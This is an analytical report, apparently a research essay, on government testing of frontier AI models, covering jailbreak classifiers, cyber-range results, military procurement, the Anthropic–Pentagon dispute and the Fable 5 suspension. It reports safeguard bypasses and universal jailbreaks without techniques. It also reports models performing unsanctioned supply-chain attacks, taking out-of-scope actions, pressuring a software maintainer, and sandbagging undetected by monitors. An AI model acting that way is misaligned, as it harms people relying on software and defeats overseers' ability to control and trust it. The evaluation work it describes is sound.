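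The early access probably made this work easier, but the center found the flaws in a product that was already public. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than a single test before release.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments several early versions of the classifiers it uses to detect jailbreaks, and they tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them individually. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, the company restructured its safeguards so that they would resist similar attacks too. Anthropic did not say whether it made this change before a launch.

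Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from presenting their cooperation as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorsed their accounts of the improvements but added no details. Still, both companies admitted serious flaws and described specific repairs, and the British institute judged OpenAI's safeguards favourably after spending months trying to break them.

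### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the clearest public case of officials using classified knowledge to improve an AI model's safeguards. Secure tests on Claude began in April 2024 with a model already on sale. After a year of tests, the NNSA's staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that checks conversations with Claude.

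Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA could not reveal everything it knew and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and had the NNSA check the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

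These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because all the errors were missed detections and the overall error rate of 3.8% must therefore equal the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the harmful share. Hardly any real users want to build a bomb. If only about 80 of the prompts were harmless, the absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless nuclear conversations would have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. When almost all nuclear conversations are harmless, even a 1% false alarm rate could produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

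When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some users' conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The only correct detection Anthropic described was of prompts from its own red team, which did not know the classifier was running.

The NNSA's help gave Claude a safeguard that Anthropic could not easily have designed alone. Other developers may also benefit, since Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the work came after release and took about 16 months from the first tests to the announcement in August 2025, so a 30-day review could not have produced the safeguard. Officials could now use the finished list to check a new model quickly before its launch.

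### Hacking tests in 2026

By 2026, models had become so capable that their hacking ability was the main concern. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, initially for selected organisations. UK AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and published its results later that month, while the public still could not use the model.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model,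 Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

UK AISI used these results to advise organisations on basic security and did not report any change to the model. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges,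 so Anthropic was not the only company with such a model. Officials need this information to plan, but it does not by itself make a model safer.

The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no way in deliberately left by its designers. A private security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

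| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

These figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there was no security team to stop the models, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

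The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its launch later that month. The institute probably tested GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy only after that model's release on September 3, because it began building its harder ranges after April and Zero Energy took five months to build.

### What OpenAI changed before releasing GPT-6 Astra

The British results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, but OpenAI had reached that conclusion about GPT-6 Astra months earlier. In August, it delayed the model's release after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Testing changed this release, but on the public evidence, the company's own testing was enough to cause the delay.

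OpenAI used the extra time at least partly to strengthen its protections. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes stricter isolation of the model inside the company, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and extra limits for users who seem risky. In a separate account of its preparations, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

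It is hard to tell how much of this is due to governments. OpenAI credits "internal and external" jailbreak testing, but its overview does not separate government findings from those of private testers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company went through its standard testing process with the government and that the government asked for no changes. Officials may have found nothing new, or passed on findings without requesting changes.

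One finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fits poorly with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. On September 28, AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models had.

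Both results can be true, since a model may behave better in most situations and worse in a few. That is a reason to have more than one tester. But the institute published this result more than three weeks after the release, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had seen it earlier or changed anything because of it.

UK AISI had already seen an attack of this kind outside a simulation, in the July 2026 exercise that got out of control. The institute counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DataCentreNews UK. Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer, who rejected its malicious code.

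### What ten failures can rule out

Suppose testers run a model ten times against a simulated network, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

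A model that fails all ten of its attempts to break into a system during testing could still succeed about a quarter of the time. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

Testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, which a government can easily afford. They would take 38 days if run one after another, so testers would have to run them in parallel to finish within a 30-day review. Failed runs might cost more than successful ones, since a stuck model may keep trying until its budget runs out.

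Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a newer version of a model is more capable. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Suppose the April version had made ten attempts at Cooling Tower and failed them all. If the two versions were equally capable, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that all three successes came from the newer one.

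Repeated success is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate on the task, as the testers set it up, is above about 78% at the same level of confidence.

The calculation for failures accounts only for chance. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers have set the model up properly. If a model fails because it cannot use the testers' tools, as o1 sometimes did, it will probably keep failing however often they repeat the test. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could do this in tests without the monitors noticing.

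### Which cases meet the standard

| Case | Before or after release? | New to the developer? | Reported change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Before | Probably little | None |
| o1, 2024 | Before | Probably little | None |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Both | Yes | Repairs to the product, enforcement and classifiers |
| ChatGPT Agent's security, 2025 | After, following early access | Yes | Both flaws fixed |
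| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2025 | Both | Yes | Patches and a restructured system |
| Nuclear classifier, 2024–25 | After | Yes | A new safeguard |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Before general release | Unclear | None |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 2026 | Probably after | Mostly confirmation | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 2026 | Before | Mostly confirmation | None |

All the reported changes came from work on safeguards or product security, while the tests of ability produced only measurements. This is because a developer can repair a classifier in days, but cannot easily remove a model's skill at hacking without making it worse at ordinary programming. It can respond to a finding about ability only by strengthening the safeguards, limiting who gets the model or delaying the launch. No developer in these cases reported taking any of these steps because of a government's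 test of ability.

The evidence that testing *before release* makes models safer is weaker than the evidence that government testing in general does. Governments are known to have found new faults before a launch in only two cases, OpenAI's biological safeguards and Anthropic's classifiers, and in both the testers had deep access over a long period.

Critics also worry that a good test result makes people careless. These cases offer little evidence of this, mainly because few of the published results were reassuring. The institutes reported in 2024 that they could get past Claude's safeguards, and in 2026 that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest British range.

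### Could private testers have done the same?

Private testers could have done much of this work. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had 16 outside researchers with relevant doctorates attack it. According to VentureBeat, 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and OpenAI fixed the problems they found before the launch. This testing was at least as useful as any of the government cases. VentureBeat gives most credit to UK AISI because it had unprecedented access to the system's internal reasoning and policies, but OpenAI could have offered the same access to a trusted private firm.

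Private firms can also measure models' hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the firm's easy challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category. The British government's range instead tested a complete attack on a defended network, but a private company helped build it.

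The nuclear classifier is the clearest exception, because no private firm could have legally compiled the same list without the government's help. Officials may have a similar advantage in parts of cybersecurity, but no public case yet shows that classified knowledge of cyberattacks led to a change in a model.

Governments also offer independence, which is harder to measure than expertise. A private tester hired by a developer may lose the next contract if it publishes an embarrassing result. A paid evaluator might have found it harder to publish UK AISI's September finding about GPT-6 Astra.

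### What would settle the question

The published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The US center has carried out dozens of evaluations, but NIST gave no examples of product improvements that resulted when it announced the center's new agreements in May 2026. Companies choose which findings to describe, so they may leave out tests that found nothing and faults they did not fix. The unpublished tests could make the record look better or worse.

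A useful record would give, for every test:

- the version tested, the dates and the kind of access
- the number of serious faults found, and how many of them the developer already knew about
- what the developer changed, and whether it did so before the launch
- whether the testers tried again, and what happened

Officials could publish most of this as totals without revealing how to carry out an attack. The second item is the hardest to collect accurately, because a company told about an embarrassing fault may say it already knew. To prevent this, the developer could give a third party a sealed list of known faults before the test begins.

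Comparing the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer's list has 20 faults, and government testers working separately find ten, five of which are on the list. The developer found half of the faults that the testers found. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are about 40 in total, including 15 that neither team has found. The real number could well be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

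A developer could find out whether government testers add anything that private ones don't by giving both the same version of a model, the same access and the same number of days. If the government testers consistently found serious faults that the private ones missed, that would justify the cost and delay of a government test. Otherwise, governments could leave most routine testing to independent private firms and concentrate on subjects on which they have classified information.

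## Does early access lead to military use and pressure on companies?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using frontier models at about the same time as other parts of the government began testing them. Critics suspect that the testing led to the use. One way to check is to compare when testing and use began at each company. Another is to look at Anthropic, which kept giving the government models to test after refusing the military's terms of use.

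### Models for classified networks

The companies' own rules were an early obstacle to military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company dropped those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024, Anthropic began making exceptions to its rules so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on censorship, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons.

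The other obstacle was the need for approved computers. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top secret cloud service, cut off from the internet, for American intelligence agencies. Bloomberg reported that the work had taken 18 months, so Microsoft must have started around November 2022, about a year before the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute.

The Defense Department also began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir announced a service that let defence and intelligence agencies use Claude with information classified up to Secret.

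In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers and already in use at the highest levels of classification. The company said these models refused less often when given classified material and were better at interpreting intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Their lower refusal rate makes them similar to the reduced-safeguard versions that testers receive, but agencies were using these models in their work rather than testing them.

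### The nuclear laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories both test and use frontier models. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bomb, announced a project with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o could help people do biological laboratory work. Six months later, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The planned uses included basic science, disease prevention, cybersecurity and nuclear security.

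In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made Claude available to about 10,000 of its staff. Livermore is one of three laboratories that work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had by then been testing Claude for 15 months.

### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes for combat and for office work. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's.

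That December, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors for unclassified work. The department could therefore give its whole workforce a frontier model through ordinary purchasing, in a version much like the one other large organisations buy.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions in its contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court opinion describes these as prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the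 company until February 27 to accept such a term. Press reports at the time said he had threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In a public statement, Amodei supported most military uses of AI, including foreign intelligence and operational planning, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved. He also worried that AI surveillance could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to security and the other that it was essential.

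The department replied that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the two uses than about who should decide. But they also disagreed about what the law allowed, since Amodei had said that some of the surveillance he feared might be legal.

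### The supply-chain risk designation

Sources date Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk to either February or March 2026 because it took several steps. On February 27, Hegseth publicly directed his department to make the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

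The label lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the label could cost the company much more than the $200 million contract.

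#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in late March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon may stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms, but according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling means the government may not use a contract dispute to make other agencies cut ties with Anthropic and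 stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was reviewing the other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of a court managing the military's AI purchases during an armed conflict. On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1.

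*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation that was already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. It left the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the law's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic.

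Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

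For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Judge Lin's order blocks the wider measures. The administration is divided about Anthropic. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put it in doubt (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

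#### Was Claude a risk?

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's staff replied in sworn statements that the company could do neither once Claude was running on a classified network, and could not see how the military was using it there. If they were right, the department already had almost complete control over its copy, and the remaining risk was that Claude might refuse a task because of its training, or that a future version might refuse more.

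A commander has good reason to worry about refusals, but a buyer can test a model for them and choose another supplier without suggesting that this one is a saboteur. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which doesn't fit well with a fear of sabotage. A phase-out is reasonable if replacements take time to install, but less reasonable if officials thought the supplier might act against them in wartime.

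The dispute also set a precedent for other suppliers. In June 2026, Trump adopted much of Hegseth's position as general policy in NSPM-11, which lets agencies drop companies that repeatedly resist the policy.

### How other developers responded

Within hours of the February 27 deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had accepted these principles. He also said the Pentagon should offer every developer the same terms.

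OpenAI's published contract wording was less restrictive than Anthropic's. It allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A change in department policy could change what the contract allows. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also relied on practical controls, such as running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems in place and involving OpenAI staff with security clearances. These controls might prevent more misuse than a contract clause the company cannot check.

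xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, Axios reported that February. With these two companies available, the Pentagon could afford to lose Anthropic, and Anthropic's refusal cost it business without necessarily preventing either of the uses it objected to.

Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in California. In Washington, four technology trade associations, including TechNet, also filed in support, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers backed the company too. Even companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms had an interest in the outcome, since they might later want to refuse something themselves.

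### The pause in cryptography research

In December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to stop some of their research, after the companies told the government what they were finding. Anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei traces the companies' disclosures back to the summer and says it is unclear whether all of them paused.

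Before this, Anthropic had published such work freely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a cipher used throughout the internet. Neither attack affected systems in use.

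The later findings were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

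They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more sympathetic to the government the next day, when he said on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

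The NSA may also make the limits more permanent. According to Geo News, it has sent the companies proposed rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses. The agency is also considering a right to see significant code-breaking results first, which would give it early access to discoveries as well as models. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The 2009 order on classification does not clearly cover research that a company does for itself, so compulsory clearances would probably need a different legal basis.

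There is a reasonable case for a temporary pause, because organisations need time to replace weak encryption and a stolen discovery could help China read messages it has already collected. The NSA also warned the public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, and published guidance on switching to the newer standards. It would have had no reason to do that if it wanted only to keep the weaknesses for its own spying.

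The case for a long pause is weaker. Independent security expert Christopher Soghoian argues that foreign companies will do the research Americans cannot, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Another source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

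### Which came first, testing or use?

There are three plausible explanations for why testing and military use have grown together:

- **Testing opened the door.** Officials learned from tests what models could do, built up relationships with the developers, and then wanted the models for themselves.
- **Procurement would have done it anyway.** The armed forces buy useful software, and companies want their business.
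- **Both follow from the models' value.** A model that is good at hacking or science is worth testing because it is dangerous and worth using because it is powerful.

If testing opened the door, companies that agreed to tests should generally have become military suppliers sooner than companies that had not. The public dates give little support to this:

| Company | US government testing | Defence or intelligence use |
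| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Agreement, May 2026 | GPT-4 on a top secret cloud, May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Agreement, August 2024 | Same model on Microsoft's cloud, May 2024; Pentagon contract, June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Nuclear tests from April 2024; agreement, August 2024 | Military use from 2024; Pentagon contract, July 2025 |
| Google | Agreement, May 2026 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 |
| xAI | Agreement, May 2026 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 |

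Every company except perhaps Anthropic had its technology in use or under contract at a security agency before it announced a testing agreement. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the testing body and Google and xAI had not announced any, but all four got Pentagon contracts with the same maximum value. The dates are not conclusive, because some companies may have given officials models informally before signing an agreement.

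Of the companies, Anthropic best fits the idea that testing led to military use. The NNSA may have begun testing Claude before the military used it, although the court doesn't give the month of the first military use. But the NNSA is part of a different department from the military, and it tested a model that any business could buy.

The evidence from the laboratories is stronger. Los Alamos evaluated an OpenAI model before it hosted one, and the NNSA tested Claude before Livermore's staff received it. A laboratory that has set up a model for secret tests can also more easily use it there later. But the laboratories employ many scientists and would probably have wanted these models without any testing programme, as universities did.

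Procurement is a good explanation for the contracts but a weaker one for the NSA's experimental use of Mythos in 2026, when Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public. The NSA may have obtained it as one of the organisations chosen to receive the preview, or through its work assessing models. If access came through assessment, this would be the clearest case of testing leading directly to use, but the public reports do not establish how the NSA got the model.

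#### Testing continued during the dispute

The dispute with Anthropic also bears on whether early access leads to military use, because the Pentagon stopped buying Claude while other officials kept testing it. In May 2026, two months after the designation, NIST announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company. In June, the US center reportedly tested an Anthropic model shortly before the government's export directive. Over the following months, Anthropic told the center and the NSA about its cryptographic findings. Judge Lin's temporary order in March had removed one legal obstacle to this cooperation by blocking the instruction that agencies cut ties with the company.

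A company can therefore lose its military contracts and remain part of the testing programme. We would expect this if the government tests models because they are dangerous, regardless of who buys them. The US center's tests of Chinese models also support this explanation, since the military is unlikely to adopt DeepSeek. But the dispute provides little evidence about whether testing encourages military use in the first place, because the Pentagon had already been using Claude for over a year when the dispute began.

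The separation was not complete either. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly trying out Mythos the same year the department ordered Anthropic's products removed. The most likely reason is that the model was too useful to ignore, which supports the explanation based on value.

Procurement and the models' own value account for most of the publicly known military use. Early testing probably sped up adoption at the nuclear laboratories and perhaps at the NSA, where the same institution had reasons both to test the models and to use them. Some records could change this assessment, such as a contract that cited a test result or evidence that a tester's methods had gone to a team planning cyber operations, but the public would be unlikely to see either.

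### Where the pressure came from

Testing played no visible part in the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. Hegseth's demand concerned the terms of a contract, and the court cited refusals that government users had encountered in their work. A developer that had never given the government an unreleased model could have faced the same demand if it sold to the military. Anthropic came under pressure despite its long record of cooperation on testing.

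The cryptography case is different because the companies' disclosures led to the request. VandeHei reports that their progress alarmed the NSA and that the administration then asked them to pause. The findings came from the companies' own tests, but the companies reported them to the bodies that run the government's testing, and those testing arrangements may have made reporting easier. It is unclear how free the companies were to refuse. Altman appears to agree with the government, but Anthropic was asking the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing in the month its research stopped, so it had reason to avoid a second dispute with the Defense Department.

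Responsible developers would probably have reported weaknesses this serious even if no government tested their models, since most security researchers warn those affected before publishing. But a company that expects that reporting a weakness will halt its research has a reason to report later, or to search less thoroughly for weaknesses. The government depends on these reports because its own testers have a model for only a few weeks, while the companies' researchers work with it every day.

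## Does voluntary access become control over release?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that officials had helped to test before their release. This is the clearest case so far of a government taking control of a release after a voluntary review, although it is much less clear that the review led the government to step in.

### June 2026, day by day

Anthropic had prepared two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, for the selected cyber defenders in the company's Project Glasswing, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak,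 although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Accounts conflict on whether the government objected before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company warned officials of the release date several times and they did not object. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. But an administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models. The official may have meant the talks after the launch, which would fit the other accounts better.

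Some officials were already worried about who had the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

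Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a press report, adds that the White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency thought the safeguards could be removed.

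On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

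Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On June 26, Lutnick allowed roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often.

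### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave three reasons for the directive. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the president's adviser, emphasised the bypass and said Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own systems.

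These reasons call for different remedies. Concern about Chinese spies is a reason to exclude users from certain countries, a faulty safeguard needs repair, and the government needs time to prepare its networks. The directive went well beyond excluding those users, and the published settlement mostly dealt with the safeguard.

The case for acting quickly is that officials can reverse a suspension but may not be able to undo the theft of a capability. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the directive as the conservative choice on this view, because officials stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Anthropic had also said publicly for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

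Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results without one. It doubted that any developer could build perfect safeguards, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic shared Amazon's findings with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

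Anthropic later reported that researchers at the US center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the protections in place when Lutnick sent the letter. The NSA could still have been right that someone could get past them.

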